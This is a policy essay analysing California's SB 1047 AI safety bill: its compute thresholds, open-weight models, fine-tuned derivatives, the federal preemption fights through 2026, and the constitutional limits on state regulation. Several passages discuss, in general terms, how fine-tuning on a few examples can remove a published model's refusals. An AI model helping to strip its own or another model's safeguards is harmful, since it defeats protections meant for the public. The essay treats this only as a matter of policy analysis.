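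Combining a compute threshold with capability tests can cover more models without burdening every developer equally. Suppose 100 models exceed 10^25 operations, a basic test for dangerous capabilities costs $200,000 per model, and the full set of duties costs $10 million per model. Applying every duty to every model would cost $1 billion. Testing all 100 first and applying the full duties only to the ten that show dangerous capabilities would cost $120 million. This approach requires tests that people can trust, and in 2024 Zoe Lofgren doubted that such tests existed. Some security duties would also have to apply before testing was complete.

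Regulators still treat the choice as open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Definitions are also slower to change under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. The Department of Technology recommends updates each year, as Orrick explains, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the operation count itself.

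### Did the cost estimates depend on the risk?

Much of the dispute between Wiener and the investors was about facts that have nothing to do with the chance of a catastrophe, such as whether a company has to hire an auditor, what the auditor charges, and whether a startup's training run costs more than $100 million. Someone could have changed their mind about AI risk without changing their view of these facts.

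Expected damages depend on the risk, so a developer who thought its model almost certainly could not cause a catastrophe should have expected to pay almost nothing in damages for one. Sceptics of the risk who still predicted ruinous liability must have been worried about something else, such as vague duties, mistaken court rulings or penalties for violations that led to smaller harms.

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends heavily on the risk. Suppose a new model would bring the public $1 billion of benefits a year, and its developer holds it back for three months to improve its safeguards. The public loses $250 million. If the model has a 1% chance of enabling a $100 billion disaster and the extra work halves that chance, the expected saving is $500 million, so the delay is worth it. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected saving is $50 million, a fifth of what the delay costs. People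 who disagree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether the same delay is a sensible precaution or a loss to innovation.

It is unclear from their letters which calculation the investors had in mind. The NVCA told Wiener that it shared his goal of safe and responsible AI, and Andreessen Horowitz praised his intentions. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, was less polite. Fortune reports that he responded "EA just doing EA things" to a posted list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The remark suggests that he did not take their fears very seriously, although he might have disliked the movement for other reasons. Someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could still have made his firm's central argument, that the bill would burden startups. Its weakness was that the bill would have directly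 covered so few startups.

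## What would the bill have meant for open-weight models?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and modify it. People in the debate over SB 1047 usually called such models "open source". The best known in 2024 were Meta's Llama models, with more than 300 million downloads according to The Markup. Many startups build their products on models that larger companies give away in this way. Critics feared that the bill would stop companies from publishing their best models, which would hurt startups and researchers who had no duties under it.

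### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user, add a filter when it discovers a weakness, or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded, and anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it to remove its trained refusals.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave figures suggesting how little fine-tuning this might take. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training text. Most changes in behaviour are harmless, but an attacker does not need OpenAI's budget to change how a model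 behaves.

Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1% chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, and safeguards on the developer's servers cut this to 0.05%. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, the chance rises back towards 1%. Selling access to the model could therefore be reasonably safe even if publishing it would be unreasonably dangerous. The developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing the weights, so it has to take nearly all its precautions beforehand, by making the model itself less capable of harm or by deciding not to publish it.

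In his reply to Fei-Fei Li, Bengio cited an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could not take the model back.

### What the bill required of an open release

The full shutdown requirement alarmed open-source developers more than any other provision, but it would have affected published models the least. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener told Zoe Lofgren that developers would not have to be able to shut down models they had open-sourced. Committee staff explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model, so a downloaded model would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

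The bill's shutdown rule for operators of large computing clusters came closest to a kill switch for other people's copies of a model, but it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Few startups running a downloaded model would have used nearly that much.

The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk mattered much more, because it also covered the risk from derivatives. The developer's tests would also have had to address later modifications, which the California Legislature defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A company planning to publish weights therefore could not have relied on tests in which the model refused to help. It would have had to test what the model could do without its refusals, probably by removing them itself.

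Other duties were an awkward fit for open models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to that model, which is easier for a company that runs the model on its own servers and logs the output. The bill required this only as far as was "reasonably possible". Developers would also have had to keep their test records for as long as a model was publicly available, plus five years. Since anyone can keep sharing copies of published weights, that might have meant keeping the records indefinitely.

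Bengio accepted that compliance with the bill would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought this was right, because society should weigh the risks and benefits of such releases democratically instead of leaving the choice to the most reckless company.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

Two startups might fine-tune a covered model that another company has published, one spending $2 million on computing and the other $12 million. Under the bill, responsibility for each result would have depended on how many operations the fine-tuning took and what they cost. The table follows the literal wording of the final text.

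| Cost of fine-tuning | Fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | More than 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| More than $10 million | A derivative; the original developer owes reasonable care | A new covered model; the fine-tuner owes all the duties |

At the 2024 price assumed earlier, $139 million for 10^26 operations, $12 million buys about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the threshold, so the startup's model is a derivative. The original company must take reasonable care that the startup's model does not cause a catastrophe, even if the company has never heard of the startup. If computing fell to a quarter of that price, $12 million would buy about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and the startup would need its own protocol, tests and audit. The original company would still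 have some responsibility, because its protocol must address the possibility that someone will use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

The $2 million model falls into a gap in the bill's definitions that the June draft did not have. That draft classed every fine-tune of up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, whatever it cost. Wiener later added a minimum cost of $10 million to the definition of a new covered model, which kept small fine-tuners from being classed as developers. The same minimum was also added to the definition of a derivative, probably by mistake, since it makes little sense there.

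A court might well have closed the gap, since the bill would have required courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. Even if a court had not, the company's lawyers could not have relied on the gap. The original model might still have materially enabled the harm, and the company's tests would have had to cover the removal of safeguards, however little that cost.

Both sides' descriptions of the rule were simpler than the bill's text. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener presented the $10 million threshold as a response to the open-source community's concerns. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, an early and sympathetic account, said that others could retrain or fine-tune a model without further tests once its original developer had tested it. After the August amendments, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies,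 complained that the bill made developers liable for "any potential harm" from models that others built on theirs.

CCIA exaggerated, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been liable. But the two descriptions are largely compatible. Small fine-tuners could work freely because the original developer had to anticipate what they might do. In June, committee staff considered whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" reduced this problem, since a developer can take care without guaranteeing the result.

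### The case that companies would stop publishing

Li (2024) made a prominent scientific attack on the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’*, an article for Fortune. She argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so liability for misuse would make developers act defensively. She also wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. She thought universities would suffer most, because they cannot afford to train large models and their students learn by studying open ones.

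Li was mistaken about the kill switch, at least for downloaded copies. Her worry about deletion had a little more basis, because the June draft let a court order a developer to delete its model if the developer had broken the rules and there had been harm or an imminent threat. The final text dropped deletion, and an order to the developer could not have removed the copies on a university's own computers. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus answered her point about prediction by noting that developers had to consider only a few very serious harms and take reasonable safeguards against them.

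Her argument about universities does not depend on the kill switch. She acknowledged that academic models were below the bill's thresholds, but students would be harmed if a company such as Meta decided not to publish its next model. The bill could have led to that decision even if it never applied to a university.

In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", the Washington Examiner reported. According to The Markup, Meta argued that developers would publish less if they feared being held responsible for everything people did with their code. Wiener replied that his bill "doesn't ban open sourcing".

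The bill would not have covered any Llama model that Meta had published by July 2024. Understanding AI's article from that month, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, notes that the largest, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The next generation could easily have exceeded it. The article argues that Meta's lawyers would then have had to consider fine-tuned versions without safeguards, and that cautious lawyers might have decided the only safe course was not to publish.

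Lofgren's August letter cited Meta as evidence that companies do act this way. Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe (House Science Committee Democrats). The decision shows that Meta was willing to withhold models from a large market, but it is weaker evidence about SB 1047, because a company that wants looser rules also gains from showing lawmakers what they might lose under strict ones.

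Several groups argued that losing open models would make AI less safe. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) described the bill as a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier and noted that researchers who study how models work internally had depended on open models. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would concentrate AI in a few large companies, and the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, expected startups to rely more on proprietary systems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, does not compete with Meta in training large models, so it had less reason than Meta to exaggerate.

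The academic opposition included 228 people who signed a letter requesting a veto. In *Open Letter*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) wrote that they wanted AI rules grounded in evidence and that this bill would stifle open-source development. They did not specify in the short letter which provision would do so. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) had been more conciliatory in August, telling Wiener that they supported responsible development and thought he could improve the bill.

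### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, who had co-signed the professors' letter for the bill, was unlikely to be hostile to openness. He co-founded Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024), an article published after the bill passed, he answered members of Congress who had made much the same arguments as Li.

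He pointed out that a developer would be liable for downstream misuse only if it had failed to take reasonable care, a duty that tort law imposes on nearly everyone else and that a software licence cannot remove. He compared the shutdown capability to the circuit breakers in an electrical grid, which have not put anyone off making electrical products. Contrary to the critics, he argued that this capability would make a model more attractive to build on, because a company that builds on a dangerous model can itself be sued and would benefit from a way to stop the model in an emergency.

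Lessig was right about liability, but his argument about circuit breakers conflicts with his assurance that the shutdown duty did not reach copies run by other people. If that assurance was correct, the duty would not have protected a startup running its own copy, because the original developer could not have stopped that copy in an emergency. The testing before release might have made open models more attractive. A startup choosing between two published models could reasonably prefer one whose developer had looked for catastrophic flaws and published its safety protocol. But the tests concerned only critical harms, while most startups worry more about a model that gives a customer bad advice.

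He also wrote that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models. That was true of models already published and new ones whose risks were reasonable, but the bill would have barred developers from publishing a new covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. In *SB 1047 is amended*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote that the bill's liability rules would make open models challenging or impossible at the future frontier, and called the bill "a kind of purgatory" for them.

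### Marginal risk

Whether the risk from an open model is unreasonable depends partly on what attackers could do without it. A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond that of tools already available. Suppose 100 groups attempt a major cyberattack. Two would succeed using search engines and existing models, and three would succeed if they also had a newly published model. The new model might help all three, but publishing it adds only one successful attack.

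Lofgren's case for open models was partly about marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists. She cited a federal report that had advised against restricting widely available weights "at this time" and recommended monitoring them for signs of danger. A regulator who follows that advice waits for evidence that open models add risk, but by the time it arrives, people will already have downloaded the model that provided it.

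SB 1047 partly adopted the idea of judging a model by the risk it adds, through its exclusion for publicly accessible information. But the exclusion applied only to information, so if a model carried out an attack itself, its developer could not have used the exclusion to argue that another model would have done the same. The developer could still have argued that the risk it added was small and therefore reasonable, and a court would have had to decide how much weight to give that argument.

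There was a good reason not to let every developer compare its model with a rival's latest one. If ten companies in turn publish models that each raise the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, each can truthfully say its own release made little difference, but together they have multiplied the chance by about 2.6.

Open models can also prevent harm. Understanding AI points out that a model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software also helps defenders fix them, and that the defensive uses may well outweigh the offensive ones. It was uncertain whether a developer could have cited these benefits in court to offset the harm. Courts do weigh benefits in ordinary negligence cases, but the bill's list of considerations for judging reasonable care did not mention them.

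The danger a release adds also depends on how soon someone else would publish an equally capable model. If a rival will do so within three months, publishing now adds perhaps three months of danger, so the marginal risk is small. But if open models trail closed ones by only a few months, the safeguards on closed models protect the public only until people can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. Someone who thinks those abilities could kill many people therefore has more reason to want rules for open models, though less reason to think that California could enforce them alone.

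Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who was first to sign the request for a veto, predicted in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The Markup noted that three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking method Stoica had helped devise. The veto left his prediction untested, but Chinese developers had evidently become competitive without the bill.

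A developer can also try to reduce the risk a model adds before releasing it, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This should survive release better than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. The bill's duty of reasonable care could have encouraged such precautions.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has limits. A model that is good at programming will probably still be of some use for hacking, and a developer can hardly remove its programming skill without ruining the product. An attacker with a collection of hacking examples might also restore some of the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. A court applying SB 1047 would have had to decide how much dangerous ability a published model could retain, and the bill set no numerical limit.

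### Where people who feared the same thing could split

Much of the argument between Li and Lessig was about what the bill required, such as whether the shutdown duty covered downloaded copies. They could have settled that without changing their views of AI risk. Li could have dropped that objection after reading the final text and still believed that Meta would stop publishing its best models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, did not deny that it might stop Meta from publishing a model. He told Understanding AI that if it did, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Its article argued that this makes sense if large models threaten human survival, but much less sense for ordinary risks. They disagreed about whether stopping Meta would be a good result largely because they differed over how dangerous the models would be.

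People who agree about the danger can still disagree about marginal risk. Suppose that publishing a model would bring the public $1 billion of benefits a year, and that two people both see a 1.5% yearly chance that someone will use a model of that kind in an attack causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1.5 billion a year. The first person thinks no other available model could do the same, so withholding this one would prevent the whole loss, and she opposes publication. The second thinks half the danger would exist anyway, so withholding the model would prevent only $750 million of the expected loss. That is less than the benefits given up, so he favours publication. In the terms used earlier, they agree about p and L but disagree about e, the share of the risk that the rule prevents.

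It is hard to say how many of the bill's actual opponents were in the second person's position. Li, Mozilla and the AI Alliance gave no estimate of catastrophic risk. Meta said it shared Wiener's goal of safe development, while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought fears of catastrophe were premature. Their objections to the bill's design made sense without any view of the danger, but some would have been hard to maintain if they had expected the next Llama to help someone start a pandemic. A company that expects this of a closed model can restrict access and keep improving its safeguards. If it expects this of an open model and cannot remove the ability before release, it should not publish the weights.

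## Should a state have made these rules at all?

Some critics doubted that one state could do much about open models. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that if California stopped a developer from publishing a modified model, someone could publish it in another state, and Californians could download it from there. They thought Congress should handle the whole subject, and OpenAI agreed. But the federal government had no binding safety rules for frontier models in 2024, and an opponent who wanted no rules at all could have made the same argument.

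### The case for Washington

OpenAI made the fullest case for federal control in its letter to Wiener of 21 August 2024. It said chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were national security matters, which federal bodies such as the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies already handle. It feared that state regulators would compete with those agencies for a small number of experts. OpenAI also wanted one set of national rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", partly to keep the American lead over China. It would have left narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

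The point about expertise is strong, because a state attorney general has no intelligence service and would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work. The point about competing for experts is weaker. California would have needed some staff to read safety protocols, but its new board would have had only nine seats, and the companies and their auditors would have done most of the testing.

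Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was almost true, though the company did object to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and the new board, but only because they were state bodies. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener also cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Their support shows that national security experts could favour a state law, but it doesn't show that California had such experts of its own.

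On 15 August, eight Californian Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, and predicted "very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The next day, Pelosi (2024), in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She described years of work on AI in Congress, including a task force led by two Californians, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte. She said that work was coming down to "if and what standards and guardrails" Congress should legislate, which left open whether there would be federal rules at all.

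Lofgren and Eshoo went further and told the Assembly's speaker that the state should defer. They wrote that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws and its special clean-air powers from federal preemption, but that the federal interest in AI was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries about it. Their argument is more believable because they were not against state regulation in general. But in her first letter, on 7 August, Lofgren complained that the bill relied on federal testing guidance that did not yet exist and questioned the evidence of risk, without saying that the subject belonged to Congress (House Science Committee Democrats). She would probably have opposed the bill on other grounds even if she had thought states were free to act.

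### The reply that Congress had not acted

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi answered Pelosi and the eight members on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. He was surprised that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to stop a state from acting. The country still had no comprehensive federal law on data privacy or net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally), and he suggested that the members write a federal AI law if they disliked California's. He also disputed Lofgren's point about guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published detailed recommendations in July, and the bill did not require developers to follow them.

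California had passed its own privacy and net neutrality laws in 2018, and Wiener had written the net neutrality law. In August 2024 he said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". His bill said it would not apply where federal law preempted it. That clause had little legal effect, because the Constitution already makes federal law supreme, but it confirms that California could not have stopped Congress from replacing the bill with something better.

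The federal argument therefore works only if a state law would make a federal law less likely, perhaps by making the problem seem less urgent. On Person B's figures from earlier, SB 1047 would do $50 million of good a year after costs. Suppose a federal law would be better enforced and do $250 million. If Congress is equally likely to pass that law whatever California does, California should go ahead, because it would gain $50 million a year until the federal law replaced its own.

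If the chance of a federal law without SB 1047 is 50%, waiting is worth $125 million a year on average. Waiting is better than passing the bill only if passing it would lower that chance below 37.5%. If the chance without the bill is below 20%, California should pass it even if doing so would rule out a federal law. People who agree completely about the danger can disagree about SB 1047 because they have different expectations of Congress.

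Expectations of federal action have not held up well so far. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which OpenAI had praised in its letter, on his first day back in office in January 2025. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Newsom was less inclined to wait than Lofgren, and wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" (Newsom).

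State laws also seem to have helped advance federal legislation. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that the drafters of a federal bill copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. He also describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws, as substantially identical. State rules for frontier models have therefore been fairly uniform, not the patchwork OpenAI feared, although Illinois also requires audits.

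Bullock studies catastrophic risks and wants government to deal with them, yet he agrees with much of OpenAI's case for federal control. Illinois requires outside audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. He doubts any state could do this as well for technology companies based elsewhere. Similarly, he says xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to make the company improve it. SB 1047 would have created a board with power over auditing rules, which would have avoided part of this problem if the state had found people able to write them.

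### Could California regulate a model trained elsewhere?

Even a wise state law can be unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly restrict that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mattered for SB 1047 because, as Gandhi told the members of Congress, the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

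In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule against state laws that control commerce in other states. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs "confined in a cruel manner", even if farmers had raised the pigs in another state. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. The justices unanimously rejected such a broad rule, according to *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, and a majority upheld the ban. After *Ross*, a company cannot defeat a state's law merely by showing that it must change what it does in other states to sell in that one.

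Two kinds of constitutional challenge survived *Ross*. The first uses a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, counts six justices in *Ross* who wanted to keep this test. The second challenge is that a state is regulating conduct that happens wholly outside it. According to *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), an industry memo from the American Innovators Network, the Court suggested that this might still be unconstitutional, particularly if the conduct does no harm inside the state. Lower courts still strike down laws for their effects elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law that controlled the price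 of drug sales between companies in other states.

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no court ever considered it. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote mainly about later bills, including New York's, but most of their objections would apply to SB 1047 too, because New York's bill also required a safety and security protocol and safeguards against critical harm. They stress that the pork farmers could change the whole farm, keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. But a developer cannot train half a model under California's rules, and a startup may find it hard to keep its model out of the state.

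*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of a state's internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. The developer of a closed model can usually do this well enough to turn Californians away, but a developer that publishes weights cannot, so the dormant commerce clause objection to SB 1047 would have been strongest for open models.

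SB 1047 went further than the pork law. California regulated only the pork that people sold there, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training and applied even to models that a company kept for itself. Suppose a Seattle company sells a chatbot in California and trains a second model in Oregon for its own research. On Gandhi's reading, the bill would cover the second model, although nobody in California can use it. The company could argue that California was regulating Oregon. California could answer that a virus designed with a stolen copy of the model would spread beyond Oregon, but a judge would accept that only if persuaded that the model could help someone design one. Whether California had the power to regulate the model could therefore have depended on the judge's view of the risk.

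The balancing test raises the same difficulty, because it counts only local benefits. By Person B's figures, SB 1047 brings the country $200 million in expected benefits a year and costs $150 million. Californians are about 12% of the population, so if the benefits are spread evenly, their share is $24 million. A judge who weighed that share against the full cost might find the burden excessive, even though the national benefits exceed the cost. The gap would shrink if the judge excluded costs to California companies, which include many of the leading developers. Judges rarely calculate this way, and three justices in *Ross* would have abandoned the balancing altogether.

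These cases do not settle the question, but a challenge to the bill's rules for closed models sold in California would probably have failed. Its rules for open models and for models used only in other states were more vulnerable. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a different constitutional ground for attacking state AI laws, partly because *Ross* narrowed the existing one, which suggests some doubt that challenges under the existing doctrine would succeed.

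### Preemption with and without federal rules

Opponents who sincerely preferred federal rules should have supported such rules when someone proposed them and hesitated to remove state laws before anything replaced them. Congress and the White House have since given them several chances to do both.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New federal safety duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | Essentially none |
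| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and loss of some funding | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on new duties in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Similar duties, scaled to the developer's size |

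The first proposal was the clearest case of blocking state rules without setting federal ones. House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of their budget bill, with exceptions such as criminal penalties. Had SB 1047 been law, the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing its civil penalties. Members of California's legislature objected that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). That argument might have failed, since Congress has sometimes overridden state rules to deregulate an industry, as it did with airline fares. The question became moot on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Its opponents had included 17 Republican governors as well as Democrats.

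Trump then tried to act without Congress. In November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and in December he signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on lawsuits and financial pressure.

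Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, under pressure from lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI that no court had yet decided. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047. His support for that bill is consistent with xAI's lawsuit because the Colorado law was about discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophes.

By then the debate in Washington had changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock reports that this persuaded Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, to work on a federal law with Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from a related Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock saw this as proof that the government needed a proper legal framework,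 because officials had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and given the company no hearing.

Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, Congress would impose real duties on frontier developers and give the agency in charge $100 million a year. In exchange, states could not pass or enforce laws specifically regulating how companies develop models for three years. State lawmakers (2026) wrote to Congress that this would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but also opposed it as written. He would have accepted replacing state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones, but thought courts would read the clause restricting states more broadly than that.

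The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July with four other sponsors, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's description of its wording, it would displace state rules like SB 1047's on published protocols, audits and incident reports. It might still allow a rule like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which does not clearly fall under any of those subjects. In November Trahan proposed going further and letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The government would then make the shutdown decision, which SB 1047 would have left to the developer.

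States have continued to act. The California Attorney General's office reports in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet tested those allegations, but a state official is now taking on the oversight role that OpenAI had wanted to reserve for the federal government.

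### Who wanted federal rules?

Scott Peters of San Diego comes closest to passing both parts of the test. He was one of the eight House members who asked for a veto in 2024, and in June 2026 he joined in releasing the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opposing a state law on catastrophic risk and then backing federal duties aimed at the same risk is consistent with wanting Washington to make the rules. But Mythos may have changed his view of the danger, so his conduct in 2026 does not prove what he thought in 2024.

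By contrast, Pelosi and two of the other eight, Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, signed a letter in November 2025, Matsui (2025), against any attempt to block state AI laws while there were "no meaningful federal protections in place". They praised SB 53, a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk, as a common-sense framework that could later align with federal standards, so they cannot have thought that the subject was always off limits to a state. Their objection to SB 1047 must have depended at least partly on what was in it, or on a hope of federal action that they had since lost.

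Lofgren, Peters, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa did not sign that letter, and Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas had left Congress by then. A missing signature is weak evidence of a member's position, since members decline to sign letters for many reasons. Lofgren believed in federal control, so she could have opposed a bare moratorium and still not wanted to celebrate state frontier laws.

OpenAI's record is less consistent with its 2024 letter. The three federal bills it endorsed there would have supported the new AI Safety Institute, provided computing for researchers and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or withhold a dangerous one. In March 2025, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the company asked for relief from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, in which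 it would give officials some access to its models and knowledge. This would have preempted state laws without imposing binding safety rules. Later that year it welcomed SB 53 as a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI had consistently wanted one national approach, but these statements made it much less clear whether it thought that approach had to be binding.

Some research and trade groups objected to AI regulation more broadly. The R Street Institute signed a joint letter asking Newsom to veto the bill (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). Its analyst Adam Thierer had proposed in May 2024 that Congress block many new AI laws for a "learning period", an idea similar to the later moratorium. Someone with that view would still have objected if Congress had passed the same bill.

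Others are harder to place. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses such as fraud, but people who prefer Congress could want strict federal rules or very light ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA, the trade association that fought SB 1047 in 2024, still wanted a "harmonized national approach" in December 2026. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that preemption was not an end in itself. Asked about mandatory audits, he answered that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. That request is sensible, but it would also suit an industry that hoped to postpone audits. His answer would be easier to interpret if Congress wrote such a definition and CCIA had to say whether it supported it.

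Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who spoke on the same panel, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But because Congress has not acted, he plans to bring back his own bill, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Lofgren and Eshoo also preferred federal control in 2024, but they asked California to wait.

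## Did positions move when the design changed?

On 19 August 2024, four days after Wiener had rewritten much of his bill, Lofgren and Eshoo asked California to wait. They welcomed some of the changes but still opposed the bill. Every other opponent also had to decide that month whether to keep opposing it, and faced a similar choice in 2025, when Wiener put forward a much narrower bill, SB 53. Anyone who objected mainly to one part of the design should have softened their opposition at least a little once that part was gone.

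### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the committee's chair a detailed list of changes and promised to support the bill if lawmakers made all of them, but not necessarily if they made only some. Each of the main amendments at least partly matched a change on that list.

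| What Wiener changed | Who had asked for it or complained | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that would have issued safety guidance and received developers' filings | Anthropic | A board, and an existing state agency with some of the division's powers |
| Dropped the perjury penalty | Anthropic, Y Combinator | Signed yearly statements of compliance |
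| Replaced "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with "reasonable care" | Anthropic | The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk |
| Limited most penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat | Anthropic | Court orders before any harm, and compulsory audits |
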